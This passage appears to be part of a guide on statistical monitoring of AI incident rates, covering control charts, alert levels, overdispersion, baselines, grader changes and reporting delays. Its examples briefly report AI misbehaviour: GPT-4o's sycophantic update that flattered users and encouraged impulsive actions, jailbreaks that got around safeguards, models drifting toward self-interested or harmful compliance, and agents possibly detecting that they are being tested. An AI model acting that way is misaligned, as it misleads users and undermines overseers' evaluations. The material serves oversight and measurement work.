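A false alarm costs more than the time of the investigators, because they usually change something afterwards. W. Edwards Deming, whose objection to numerical goals came up earlier, called needless changes to a stable process "tampering" and demonstrated their effect with a funnel. In the version that the Deming Institute describes, someone drops marbles through the funnel onto a sheet of paper, trying to get them to stop as close as possible to a target. Each marble rolls a little in a random direction. Deming compared four rules for positioning the funnel before the next drop:

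1. Leave it over the target.
2. Move it from its current position by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction.
3. Place it as far from the target as the last marble landed, but on the opposite side.
4. Place it over the spot where the last marble landed.

Let $e_k$ be the random roll of marble $k$, with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $z_k$ be the marble's final distance from the target along one direction. The funnel starts over the target.

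| Rule | Error of marble $k$ | Variance of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $z_k = e_k$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| 2 | $z_k = e_k - e_{k-1}$ | $2\sigma^2$ |
| 3 | $z_k = e_k - z_{k-1}$ | $k\sigma^2$ |
| 4 | $z_k = e_k + z_{k-1}$ | $k\sigma^2$ |

Rule 2 doubles the variance, even though it seems sensible. If a marble happens to roll two centimetres to the right, the operator moves the funnel two centimetres to the left, and the next marble starts from the wrong place. Under rules 3 and 4 the errors grow without limit, as Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* notes. Rule 3 makes the marbles swing from side to side, while rule 4 makes them drift away from the target.

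A chatbot developer could end up following rule 2 when adjusting a safety filter. It might accept an average of 100 mildly harmful replies a week, with a standard deviation of 10, because a stricter filter would block too many legitimate questions. After a week with 112, it tightens the filter just enough to prevent 12 replies, and after a week with 91, it loosens the filter just enough to allow 9 more. If it adjusts the filter this way every week, the average stays at 100 but the standard deviation rises to 14. Rule 4 resembles calibrating each month's grader against the previous month's labels instead of a fixed reference set, so that each month's errors carry over to the next.

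Adjusting in response to a deviation can help if the deviation would otherwise last. If attackers have learned to evade a filter, for example, next week's incident rate will also be high, and tightening the filter helps. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, argues that the conditions that make adjustment harmful are uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control has worked well for decades. A developer that can't tell whether a deviation will last can correct a fraction $\lambda$ of it. If the deviations are pure chance, this raises the variance from $\sigma^2$ to $2\sigma^2/(2-\lambda)$, so correcting a fifth of each deviation raises the variance by only 11%.

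### Building a control chart

A control chart is a plot of a measure over time with limits that ordinary variation should seldom cross. The u-chart is the version for incidents per unit of exposure. Mohammed, Worthington and Woodall (2008), in *Plotting basic control charts*, distinguish two phases: the analyst first uses past data to set a baseline, then uses the chart to monitor new data. The steps for the coding agent are:

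1. Choose a period and a unit of exposure, here weeks and millions of tasks.
2. Collect baseline data. SPC for Excel's *u Control Charts* recommends at least 25 periods, which takes about half a year with weekly data and two years with monthly data.
3. For each week $i$, divide the number of incidents $c_i$ by the exposure $n_i$ to get the rate $u_i$.
4. Draw the centre line at the total number of incidents divided by the total exposure:

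$$\bar u = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

5. Calculate limits for each week from the Poisson standard deviation:

$$\bar u \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar u}{n_i}}$$

6. Look for the causes of any baseline weeks outside the limits, decide whether to leave those weeks out, and recalculate.
7. Fix the centre line and add new weeks as they come in, with limits that depend on each week's exposure.

If the agent wrongly deleted files 500 times in 100 million baseline tasks, the centre line is 5 per million. Here are three later weeks:

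| Tasks (millions) | Incidents | Rate per million | Lower limit | Upper limit | Outside the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.0 | 0 | 11.7 | No |
| 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 | No |
| 9 | 67 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 7.2 | Yes |

Only the week with the lowest rate is outside its limits, because its rate comes from nine million tasks and chance affects it less. Using the same limit for every week would raise too many alarms in weeks with few tasks and too few in weeks with many.

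Control limits are based on how the system ordinarily performs, so they don't show whether it meets the target chosen for it. If the target for the agent is 3 incidents per million tasks, a rate that stays around 5 will miss the target without raising an alarm. A single week at 2.9 wouldn't establish that the agent had met the target, because with an underlying rate of 5, a week with four million tasks would have a rate below 3 about 2% of the time by chance. To meet the target, the developer has to change the agent or restrict what it can do.

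#### Run rules

A modest but lasting increase can stay inside the limits for months. Analysts therefore also use run rules, which raise an alarm when several points form an unlikely pattern. Mohammed and colleagues list three that are in wide use:

- eight or more consecutive points on the same side of the centre line
- two out of three consecutive points more than two standard deviations from the centre line, on the same side
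- eight or more consecutive points that all rise or all fall

Each rule adds false alarms. For normally distributed data, the three-sigma limits alone raise a false alarm about once in 370 periods. A stable process also produces a run of eight on one side about once in 255 periods. Together, the limits and the first two run rules give a false alarm about once in 120 periods. The trend rule adds few false alarms, since eight given points form an unbroken rise or fall by chance only about once in 20,000 times. But Mohammed and colleagues cite research showing that it doesn't detect trends in the underlying rate.

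False alarms also become more frequent as a developer adds charts. With three-sigma limits, a developer that charts 20 kinds of misbehaviour each week can expect a false alarm about every four months. That is manageable, but if the developer also uses the run rules, it will get one about every six weeks.

A rate below the lower limit also needs explaining, because it may reflect an improvement worth keeping or a failure in the grader or the logging. Points that stay unusually close to the centre line are suspicious too. Mohammed and colleagues describe Deming's example of a frightened inspector who invented failure rates just below the permitted level, so the recorded rates varied much less than they would by chance.

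### Alert levels in aviation

Aviation uses a simpler version of the control chart to set its alert levels. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* takes the mean and standard deviation of the preceding period's rates and draws three lines for the new period, at one, two and three standard deviations above the mean. In its worked example, yearly accident rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the lines for the next year are at 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

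Crossing a line isn't always enough for an alert. The slides *Safety Performance Measurement* give a separate pattern for each line:

| Line | Pattern that triggers an alert | Chance for a stable, normally distributed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3 SD | one point above the line | 0.13% |
| Mean + 2 SD | two or more consecutive points above it | 0.05% |
| Mean + 1 SD | three or more consecutive points above it | 0.40% |

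Each percentage is the chance that a given point, or a given set of two or three points, fits the pattern. With monthly data, the three patterns together would raise a false alarm about once in 16 years if the mean and standard deviation were exact.

In practice they aren't exact. A standard deviation calculated from 12 monthly rates has an error of about 20%, and one from four yearly rates about 40%. ICAO's formula also divides by the number of points $N$, which tends to make the result too small. Dividing by $N - 1$, as is usual for a sample, would raise the highest line in the example from 4.5 to 4.7.

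Unlike the Poisson formula, the observed spread includes every source of variation in the old data. But alert levels based on it don't adjust for changes in exposure, and they follow any gradual deterioration when the developer or airline recalculates them each year. A table from the TCAA, Tanzania's aviation regulator, pairs alert levels that an airline resets every year or two with a separate target, such as a 5% improvement in the annual mean. An airline whose rate slowly worsens might never trigger an alert, but it would miss the target.

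### When incidents are too rare for the chart

Three-sigma limits work well only if each period has enough incidents. If a chatbot averages 0.5 severe incidents a month, the Poisson standard deviation is 0.71 and the upper limit is $0.5 + 3 \times 0.71 = 2.6$. Three incidents in a month therefore raise an alarm. The chance of at least three is

$$1 - e^{-0.5}\left(1 + 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{2}\right) = 0.014$$

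1.4% of ordinary months raise a false alarm, about ten times the 0.13% expected from a normal distribution. The lower limit is negative, so even a month without incidents cannot signal an improvement.

| Average incidents per period | High count that raises an alarm | False alarms from high counts | Low count that signals improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 or more | 1.4% | none |
| 3 | 9 or more | 0.4% | none |
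| 10 | 20 or more | 0.3% | 0 |
| 20 | 34 or more | 0.3% | 6 or fewer |
| 100 | 131 or more | 0.2% | 69 or fewer |

The lower limit is above zero only when a period averages more than nine incidents. At 0.5 incidents a month, each period would have to be longer than 18 months.

Raising the alarm threshold from three incidents to four would reduce false alarms to 0.2% but slow detection. If the true rate tripled to 1.5 a month, the alarm would take about 15 months on average instead of about five. The run-of-eight rule doesn't reliably detect improvement, because a system with an unchanged rate has a 1.8% chance of going any given eight months without an incident. For harms this rare, charts of the time or exposure between incidents work better.

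### Overdispersion

Large counts can also cause false alarms if they vary more than the Poisson model predicts (overdispersion). In the earlier example of 100 incidents a month in batches of ten, the Poisson limits would be 70 and 130, and about 27% of ordinary months would fall outside them.

An analyst can check for overdispersion by comparing the variance of the baseline counts with their mean. If exposure is constant, the Poisson model predicts a ratio of about 1, but the ratio for the batches is 10. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* found the same problem in a comparison of 41 institutions that treat acute heart conditions, with an estimated overdispersion of 4.39. Several institutions looked abnormal before the correction for overdispersion, but afterwards only one triggered an alert for poor results and one other did better than expected.

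#### The negative binomial distribution

The usual replacement for the Poisson model is the negative binomial distribution, which allows the underlying rate to differ from one period to the next. Its variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{r}$$

where $r$ measures how steady the underlying rate is. A large $r$ gives almost the same results as the Poisson model, while a small one gives much more variation. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, a study of disease surveillance in Western Australia, estimates $r$ from the mean and variance of the baseline counts:

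$$r = \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2 - \mu}$$

For the batches, the mean is 100 and the variance is 1,000, so $r$ is about 11. Limits three standard deviations from the mean are now at 5 and 195, and the share of months with a false alarm falls from 27% to about 0.4%.

With a very large system, even slight overdispersion matters. A chatbot with 10,000 minor incidents a week would have Poisson limits only 3% above and below the mean, and a school holiday could push the rate past them. For charts with large samples, analysts often use a method by the statistician David Laney. They express each period's rate as a number of Poisson standard deviations from the centre line, $z_i$, and calculate the average change between neighbouring periods:

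$$\sigma_z = \frac{\text{mean of } |z_i - z_{i-1}|}{1.128}$$

They then multiply the distance from the centre line to each limit by $\sigma_z$. According to Minitab's *Overdispersion and underdispersion*, a $\sigma_z$ of 1 means the chart needs no adjustment.

#### Why wider limits can hide a problem

Wider limits stop the alarms but don't remove the faults. In the batch example, the limits now count faulty updates as ordinary variation, so an update that harms an extra 60 users in an average month goes unnoticed. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* therefore recommends statistical correction only as a last resort, after a search for the missing explanations. Spiegelhalter (2005), in *Handling over-dispersion of performance indicators*, considers both approaches, including better risk adjustment and a model that estimates the extra variation.

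An AI developer can often do better than a hospital because it can trace many incidents to a particular fault. It can chart the number of faults, which roughly follows a Poisson distribution, separately from the number of users each fault affects. A rise in the number of faults suggests that the developer is testing its updates less well, while a rise in users affected per fault suggests that it is taking longer to notice and withdraw bad updates. Wider limits still make sense for the remaining variation that nobody can explain.

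### Leaving an event out of the baseline

An unusual event during the baseline period can distort every later comparison with that baseline. Suppose a system's monthly rate was 2 in six months of the year and 4 in the other six. The mean is 3, the standard deviation is 1, and aviation's highest alert level for the next year is 6. If a faulty update had raised the rate in one month from 4 to 16, the alert level would be 15.2, and a monthly rate of 15 the next year could pass without an alert.

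NCSS's *U Charts*, a manual for statistical software, advises analysts to find the cause of any baseline point outside the limits and remove that point from the calculation. For AI systems this is too lenient, since a developer can find a cause for almost any bad week and the same kind of cause may return. A stricter rule has three conditions:

1. Someone has identified the cause from evidence other than the high count, such as a release log.
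2. The developer has documented the event, including its dates, the data removed and the person who approved the decision.
3. The cause is unlikely to recur.

If an event meets all three conditions, the analyst removes the affected period's incidents and exposure from the baseline. The incidents still count towards that year's total and any harm budget, because people were still harmed.

Developers have an incentive to apply such a rule selectively. If the baseline year has 10 incidents a month plus 60 from a single event, its total is 180. Keeping the event in the baseline makes an ordinary year of 120 look like an improvement of a third. If another event happens the next year, the developer may want to call it exceptional and leave it out. The rule is useful only if it applies equally to good and bad results, and if somebody outside the team that has to meet the target decides which events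 are exceptional.

#### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

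The event largely meets the first two conditions. OpenAI published a dated account and an early assessment of the cause. According to that assessment, the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

How likely the event is to recur depends on how broadly one defines it. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release, so the same mistake should be less likely. But if the event is defined as "an update that changes behaviour in a way the tests don't measure", it could easily happen again. Before the release, results from the standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI concluded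 that its tests would never catch everything. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem without an easy fix.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the April update was one of them, one in five had failed this way. That is compatible with a true chance of anywhere from 0.5% to 72% per update, a range too wide to call a repeat unlikely. The event should therefore stay in a baseline for ChatGPT as a whole, but could reasonably be left out of one that covers only the periods between updates.

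Such a baseline wouldn't be zero, because chatbots are also sycophantic in ordinary weeks. According to Anthropic figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 38% of those about spirituality. OpenAI's release process didn't measure sycophancy in April 2025, so the company would have to grade saved conversations to calculate a baseline for that period.

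#### A jailbreak that spreads online

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. When one spreads on social media, harmful replies may rise sharply for a few days until the developer blocks it. The cause is easy to identify and document, but the event fails the third condition. IBTimes UK describes a case in which researchers slightly altered a widely shared prompt to make ChatGPT produce graphic images, and found that further small changes still worked after an attempt to block it. Users will keep looking for new jailbreaks, so these surges belong in the baseline even though each prompt may stop working.

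#### An outage of the safety filter

A filter that stops working looks like the best candidate for exclusion, since the developer can repair it and record exactly when it was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an outage that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models, because a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges.

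Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company had found and documented the cause, but it said the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". By that assessment, outages as a class do not meet the third condition.

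The missing logs would also make the outage look like a long period with no incidents. Suppose a system logs only 70 million of its 100 million exchanges and records 700 incidents. Dividing by all 100 million gives a rate of 7 per million, although the rate in the logged exchanges is 10 per million. Once logging resumes, the rate will seem to jump by 43%. Whether or not the outage might recur, the analyst should either grade the missing transcripts afterwards, as Anthropic did, or leave the unlogged exchanges out of the total. If only the blocking fails and logging continues, the incidents are real data and should be kept.

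### Whether recurring exceptions belong in the baseline

All three examples involve unusual events of a kind that may well recur. The argument for keeping such events in the baseline is that they affect users. If a system has 10 incidents in an ordinary month and two faulty updates a year, each causing 60 more, it has 240 incidents a year. A baseline that excludes both updates is 120, which the system will exceed every year unless its developer gets better at releasing updates. On this view, faulty updates are part of the common-cause variation of a company that releases software often.

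The argument for leaving them out is that a baseline also has to help people notice the next event. The faulty update in the alert-level example raised the highest level from 6 to 15.2. If every such event widens the limits, each failure makes the chart less sensitive to later ones. People may also stop looking for causes once they regard the failures as normal.

The European railway method is a partial compromise because it gives unusual years less weight and can leave out one exceptional accident, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether a similar accident is likely.

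For an AI system, it seems better to calculate two baselines. The control chart's baseline should leave out identified events, even if they may recur, so that the limits stay narrow enough to detect the next one. To judge harm against a target, the developer should use a baseline that includes every event that fails the three-part rule. In the example, the chart would have a centre line of 10 a month and the target would start from 20. The developer has to decide in advance what each baseline will be used for, or it could quote whichever looks better. It should also track the share of updates that cause an event, because halving that share in the example would prevent 60 incidents a year, as many as halving the ordinary rate. If the rate stays high after an event, the developer needs to calculate a new baseline.

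## When the underlying rate or the measurement keeps changing

A control chart compares new data with a stable past, which a chatbot seldom has. Its data are usually non-stationary, meaning that the underlying rate, the exposure or the measurement changes over time. Six kinds of change cause most of the trouble, and each leaves a different trace:

| Source of change | Usual effect on the series | How to recognise it |
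|---|---|---|
| New model, setting or system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) | A step on the day of the change | The developer's change log has a matching entry, and old and new versions answer the same prompts differently |
| Different users or tasks | A drift, or a step when a new product opens | The total moves, but the rates within each group stay level or move the other way |
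| Season | A swing that returns every week or year | Earlier weeks or years show the same swing |
| New grader | A step, often in several categories at once | The new grader also gives old conversations different labels |
| New reporting rule | A step in the count, mostly among mild incidents | Severe incidents, which both rules cover, stay level |
| Late reports | A false fall in the latest months | The counts for those months grow in later editions of the data |

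### Changes to the system

A step is harder to date when the developer makes several changes close together. In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. From 4 March to 7 April, Anthropic had the agent reason less by default. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made the agent repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in sessions that users resumed after more than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write less reduced the quality of its code. Each change affected different users on different dates, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation, and its tests didn't reproduce the problems.

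A large change in a small group of users can be hard to see in the overall incident rate. If a bug makes incidents ten times as common in 2% of sessions, the overall rate rises by only 18%. Splitting the rate by product, version and setting makes such a bug much easier to see.

A model can change while its name stays the same, and outsiders have no log of the changes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of the GPT-5 model that OpenAI offers to programmers, one from August 2025 and one from October. Both used the same 14 opening prompts and a simulated user who was prone to delusions. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy, as helpful ones, such as pushing back. In October it showed roughly ten times as many helpful behaviours as harmful ones. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two tests, so a difference in procedure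 probably doesn't explain the reversal. Fourteen prompts were enough to detect a change this large, though they are too few to estimate a rate.

### Changes in use

Williams and colleagues write that people's requests to ChatGPT change because of new applications, world events, new connections to other software, and seasons. A change in privacy settings can also alter which conversations a developer can sample.

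Seasonal effects are hard to separate from differences between model versions when each version lasts only weeks. In that study, the GPT-5.1 sample ends in early December 2025 and the GPT-5.2 sample continues to the end of January, so comparing the two models also compares term time with a period that includes the Christmas holidays.

Hospitals have longer records, but *Making data count* (NHS England and NHS Improvement, 2019) says people often overstate the effect of seasons even there. The guide recommends a separate chart for each process that really differs, such as Monday admissions to a hospital. It advises against separate charts for "winter", because cold weather and flu don't follow the calendar. If icy pavements cause extra falls, the chart should separate icy days from other days.

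The guide also warns against the usual way to handle seasonal variation, a 12-month rolling average. Like the five-year averages for US road deaths, it responds slowly. If a rate doubles from 10 to 20 in the latest month, the average rises only to 10.8. The average can also change because an old month drops out. In the guide's example of staff sickness, the rolling average appeared to show a sixth month of deterioration in September 2017, although the monthly figures showed a significant improvement.

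### Changes in the record

In October 2007, the US aviation regulator widened its definition of a runway incursion to include every mistake on the airport surface, even if no other aircraft, vehicle or person was involved. The US Department of Transportation expected the reported total to triple. The number of serious incursions, in which a collision was narrowly avoided, barely changed. The US Congress's audit office counted 24 in fiscal year 2007 and 23 in fiscal year 2008, with two weeks of the year left (GAO, 2008). If the total triples while the serious count stays flat, the increase is probably due to the new definition rather than to less safe runways.

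The US crash data for automated vehicles have a similar break. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the reporting threshold and mostly ended duplicate reports from several companies. Both changes lower the count. NHTSA publishes the data from before and after that date in separate files, and anyone who joins them will see a fall caused by the new reporting rules. An analyst can compare the two periods by following crashes that both versions of the order cover, such as those in which an airbag deployed.

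A new grader can shift the measured rate. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search and recommendation software, warns that the company behind a commercial grading model may replace it without notice. The monitoring system therefore records the grader's identity with every run and compares each run's scores with baselines from two past windows. The recorded identity won't reveal a replacement that keeps the same name, so the developer can also have the grader label the same stored conversations each week and check whether the labels change.

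### Variation within one deployment

Williams and colleagues found that comparing models by a single rate for each version, as developers often do, can be misleading. They compared how much each misbehaviour's weekly rate varied while one model was in use with how much it changed between successive models. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between deployments, so a typical misbehaviour's rate could depend more on the week than on the model. Above the 75th percentile the order reversed, and the largest changes came with new models.

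OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments, so part of the variation within a deployment may come from changes to the product. The analysis also leaves out weeks with small samples, as well as GPT-5.4, whose data covered too little of its time in use.

Chance is another likely contributor. The main GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations over about seven weeks, or 27,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, unsafe help on self-harm, at 5 per 100,000, would produce between one and two flags a week on average, so weeks with none or three would be ordinary. Concealing uncertainty, at 244 per 100,000, would produce about 66 flags a week with a standard deviation of 8, so large swings there would be much better evidence of a real change.

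Despite these doubts, a developer should check the incident rate between releases as well as at each one. A sample from the first week after a launch may not represent later weeks well, and a model that meets its target that week can miss it a month later even if no new version has been released.

### Standardising to a fixed mix of use

If the mix of users or tasks changes, the developer can calculate what the rate would have been with the old mix. It divides use into groups, gives each group $g$ a fixed weight $w_g$, and applies those weights to the current rates $r_g$:

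$$r_{\text{std}} = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

Waymo's human benchmark uses the same kind of weighting for parts of a city. Here is an imaginary chatbot that improves in every group while its total gets worse:

| | Routine questions | Personal advice | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use in spring | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of use in autumn | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Incidents per 100,000 in spring | 2 | 40 | 5.8 |
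| Incidents per 100,000 in autumn | 1.5 | 30 | 7.2 |
| Autumn rates with the spring mix | 1.5 | 30 | 4.35 |

The rate falls by 25% in both groups, but the overall rate rises by 24% because more people ask for personal advice, which is riskier. If the mix of requests had stayed as it was in spring, the autumn rate would have been 4.35, a fall of 25%. This standardised rate is the better measure of whether the chatbot handles the same requests more safely. The overall rate is still the one to use for a harm budget, since the additional incidents hurt people whatever caused them.

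If the groups' rates move in opposite directions, standardisation can't settle whether the overall rate rose or fell, because the answer can depend on which mix is used. If the rate for routine questions fell from 2 to 1 while the rate for personal advice rose from 40 to 45, the standardised rate would fall by 7% with the spring mix but rise by 2% with the autumn mix. The developer should then report the two groups separately.

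The groups also need to be narrow enough. If people who ask for personal advice start to bring more serious problems, the rate within that group will rise even if the chatbot handles each kind of problem as it did before. A new use, such as an agent that manages bank accounts, has no weight in the old mix, so the developer has to track it as a separate series until it has a baseline.

### A fixed reference set of conversations

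Another way to remove changes in use is to give every version the same conversations. OpenAI describes doing this with stored conversations from real use, continued by different models. The method is the deployment simulation described earlier, except that the conversations stay fixed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing each update both on a fixed set and on a fresh one that reflects new kinds of use. It also defines a simple measure of drift:

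$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces for request $x$, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. $D$ is the share of requests for which this type changes, whether for better or worse. If an update fixes 50 bad outcomes and creates 50 new ones, all 100 changes count toward $D$, although the failure rate stays the same. A change from a safe answer to a dangerous one does not count, because both are classed as answering. *RADE* therefore pairs $D$ with a separate check of whether the answers are correct.

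Even an unchanged model has a $D$ above zero, since it can respond differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites tests from 2023 in which the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 disagreed with themselves 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Kaplan therefore starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to measure how much apparent drift is noise.

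Kaplan then trained two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, and tested them with a fixed set of questions. The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so adding more questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. The change was concentrated in self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests, so a single score across all the questions would have missed it.

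When one of the models reasoned before answering, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A developer that tests only the default setting could therefore miss a problem that appears when users or operators turn reasoning down. Anthropic, for example, turned it down for Claude Code in March.

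A detectable shift of a few percentage points is also hundreds of times larger than an incident rate of 10 per 100,000. A few hundred questions can show that a model's tendencies have changed, but estimating the rate of a rare incident takes hundreds of thousands of conversations. The question set also becomes outdated as people find new uses for the system and new ways to attack it. OpenAI adds that, in tests of agents, inconsistencies in simulated tool responses may let the model detect that it is being tested.

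### Running old and new graders side by side

A developer that replaces its grader should have both graders label the same conversations for a while, to separate a change in the labels from a change in the system. According to Kaplan, grader biases that stay the same cancel in a before-and-after comparison, unless the change in behaviour falls entirely within the grader's blind spots. There is no reason to expect the biases of two different graders to cancel.

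A conversion factor calculated from the overlap can mislead when the true incident rate changes. Suppose the old grader is exactly right and flags 40 conversations per 100,000, while the new one flags the same 40 plus 20 harmless ones. The developer might then divide all later figures by 1.5. If the true rate halves to 20, the new grader flags 40, and dividing by 1.5 gives about 27. The factor understates the improvement because the false flags don't fall with the incidents.

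Regrading old conversations with the new grader is safer, since it puts both periods on the same scale. Williams and colleagues did something similar when they recalculated GPT-5's results on difficult prompts to make them comparable after the graders changed. Regrading is possible only if the developer has kept a representative sample of old conversations, which privacy rules or users' deletion requests may prevent. Regrading also leaves the new grader's errors in both periods, and those errors may differ between periods if the two models write differently.

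### Correcting for late reports

Developers that grade their own traffic can count incidents within days, but public databases and regulators have to wait for reports. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month. If, by the end of September, people have reported 95 of the incidents from June, 85 from July, 60 from August and 20 from September, the record will show a steep decline even though the number of incidents stayed constant.

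The correction divides each month's count by the share of its incidents that should have arrived by now:

$$\hat N_t = \frac{C_t}{F(T-t)}$$

$C_t$ is the number of incidents from month $t$ reported so far, $T$ is the current month, and $F(d)$ is the share of a month's incidents that people usually report within $d$ months. An analyst can estimate $F$ by saving each edition of the data and measuring how much the counts for past months grow between editions.

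In the example, the correction multiplies September's 20 reports by five and gives the right answer of 100, but it also multiplies the noise. The newest figure, which people most want to know, is therefore the least reliable. Under the Poisson model, the September estimate is uncertain by about plus or minus 44, compared with plus or minus 20 for a complete month.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham, Chen and colleagues, applies this correction to two sets of media reports in the AI Incident Database. For driverless cars, the average delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. The fitted delay curve has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports raises the average. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7% of incidents entered the database within four months. The correction still multiplied the latest month's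 count by up to five.

The method fails if reporting speeds change. If press interest raised the share of incidents reported in the first month from 20% to 40%, the correction would double the estimate for an ordinary month from 100 incidents to 200. Reporting delays for deepfakes have already changed a lot. Before 2019, some cases entered the database several years late. Legal deadlines don't remove the problem. Under the US crash-reporting order, the deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, and NHTSA notes that makers of driver-assistance systems may learn of one only if the owner contacts them.

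### Change-point and hidden-state models

After these corrections, the analyst may still want to know when the underlying rate changed. A change-point model divides the series into segments, each with its own average. A common version chooses the division that minimises

$$\sum_j \sum_{t \in \text{segment } j} (y_t - \bar y_j)^2 + \beta K$$

where $y_t$ is the rate in month $t$, $\bar y_j$ is the average of segment $j$, $K$ is the number of changes and $\beta$ is a penalty for each one. If the rate is 2 for six months and then 4 for six months, a single segment has a squared error of 12, while two segments have an error of zero plus the penalty. The model reports a change only if $\beta$ is below 12. A low penalty finds changes in noise, and a high one misses real changes.

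A hidden-state model instead assumes that the system switches between a few unobserved conditions, such as "normal" and "crisis", each with its own typical rate. It estimates how likely each condition was in each month. It fits a rate that repeatedly rises and recovers better than a change-point model does, which is suited to a rate that shifts and stays at its new level.

Abraham and colleagues tried both, borrowing an idea from public health. They define six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. A formula assigns each month to a phase based on the level of incidents and their recent trend.

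#### Driverless cars

The driverless-car series has 75 incidents over the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of months. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report every collision, so Abraham and colleagues could check the phases from media reports against mandatory records.

The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was therefore

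$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

This result is partly due to months when the media database had no incidents. There were 46 of these among the 85 months compared, and none could match because California recorded at least one collision every month. (The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.) But only 13 of the other 39 months matched. Shifting the media series by up to six months to allow for late reports didn't produce a significant correlation either.

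After the robotaxi operator Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The suspension appears as a rise in the media database, because journalists were writing about Cruise.

The hidden-state model failed because it assumed that the counts in each state follow a bell curve, but the monthly counts took only five values, from 0 to 4. The fitted states collapsed onto single numbers, so they added little information beyond the counts. Abraham and colleagues also chose six states to match their six phases, not because the data supported six. They suggest a version based on the Poisson distribution for such sparse data.

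The phase labels were also sensitive to the choice of threshold. Raising one threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations above the mean shifted 26 months between "endemic unmitigated" and "endemic mitigated". The two "rare" phases never appeared, because the series averages 0.6 incidents a month and even one incident puts a month above average.

#### Deepfakes

The deepfake series has 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody records exposure to deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub as a substitute. They adjusted for press attention with Google searches for "deepfake", then looked for changes in the number of incidents beyond what these two measures and the general trend predicted.

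The algorithm found two change-points, but only the one in March 2022 began a new phase. The adjusted level was low before then and averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean over the next 43 months. The raw counts did not surge until 2023, about a year after the change in the adjusted series.

The broad pattern held across a range of penalties and assumptions about exposure, but the date of the shift is less certain. With a lower penalty, the model found five segments, and the clearly elevated one began in January 2023. In that version, the exposure-adjusted rate for the last eight months, February to September 2025, was back near the long-run average, even though those months had the most incidents, 13.2 a month. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk fell or the popularity measure grew faster than the incidents. Without a better measure of exposure, the claim that the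 shift is irreversible seems too strong.

#### Statistics and expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no such statistical procedure is enough to determine a risk from incident reports. They want panels of experts to declare the phase, as public health agencies do, with the statistics as one input. Abraham and colleagues used judgement themselves when they called deepfakes since March 2022 unmitigated. The six-phase formula had classified them as "endemic and mitigated", but no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level.

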